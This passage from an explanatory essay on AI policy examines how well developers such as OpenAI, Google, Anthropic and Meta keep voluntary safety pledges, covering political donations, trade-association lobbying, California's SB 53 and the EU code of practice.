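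A company's formal position may also differ from the political causes its leaders fund. In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, became one of the main funders of Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation of AI. The group's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a bill requiring the largest developers to publish and follow safety protocols. When the governor signed an amended version that December, OpenAI welcomed it. Brockman gave his own money, so his donations don't commit OpenAI any more than an engineer's signature on a letter does. But legislators who see what happened to Bores will draw conclusions about the risk of writing the next bill, whatever OpenAI's official position.

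Lobbying by trade associations is easy to overlook, because a company can stay silent while an association it pays for opposes a bill. The Consumer Technology Association, whose members include Google and Amazon, lobbied against SB 53 although both companies had signed the Seoul commitments. An auditor should ask each member whether it agrees with the association's position, and record a refusal to answer.

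A check of a company's consistency also has to cover the legislation it drafts. Anthropic has the best record of the large developers on SB 53, but the federal bill it was circulating in October 2026 omitted the slowdown its chief executive had called for and would have overridden some state laws. Meta has been more predictable. It signed at Seoul, refused to sign the European code in July 2025, and rejected a coordinated slowdown in 2026. It signed the White House accord, which included little that Meta had opposed.

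### Whether a badly kept pledge still helps

Supporters of voluntary commitments can accept most of these findings and still argue that a weak pledge is better than none. A pledge can establish a norm, give critics and employees something to hold a company to, or become the first draft of a law.

There is some evidence for the norm. Before the Seoul summit, only a few developers had published a safety framework, and within nine months most of the large Western ones had. Some of the frameworks were poor, but outsiders could now compare them and criticize what was missing.

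The Gemini dispute shows how critics can use a pledge. Because Google had signed the Seoul commitments, 60 lawmakers could accuse it of breaking its word instead of only asking to see its safety report, and Google felt it had to answer. There is less evidence that pledges give employees similar leverage. When Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable models, resigned in May 2024, he complained that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had publicly promised that work a fifth of the computing power it had secured at the time of the promise. The promise made his criticism more damaging, but it had not secured the computing power for his team.

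The strongest evidence is in the law. SB 53 makes the safety frameworks promised at Seoul compulsory. It also requires a developer to publish its report on a new frontier model before or at the same time as it deploys the model, which fixes the problem that made the Gemini dispute so hard to settle. The law exempts releases whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google might argue that an "experimental" release qualifies, but it would struggle to make that case for a product that anyone could use for free.

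The European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, asks developers of the most capable models for a similar framework and for a report on each model before they put it on the European market. Signing the code is voluntary, but the underlying AI Act applies to all developers, including Meta, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those that break the Act.

It is less certain how much credit the pledges deserve for these laws. A California senator introduced SB 1047, which included safety protocols, in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit. Legislators could have copied the idea from the framework Anthropic published in 2023. The joint pledge probably helped more modestly, by making it awkward for companies to claim that a framework was impossible or too expensive when they had already agreed to write one.

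A pledge can also delay a law, as the oil industry's preference for voluntary practices did for years. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling concluded that self-policing can supplement government oversight but can't replace it. Legislators can use a pledge as a draft for a law and add the dates and penalties it lacks. If they treat the pledge as sufficient, the public has to depend on whatever the companies choose to disclose.

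Turning a pledge into law can reduce what the public learns. Under the European code, developers send their full model reports to the Commission's AI Office but have to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce a serious risk. A company could therefore comply with the code while telling the public less than it promised in Seoul.
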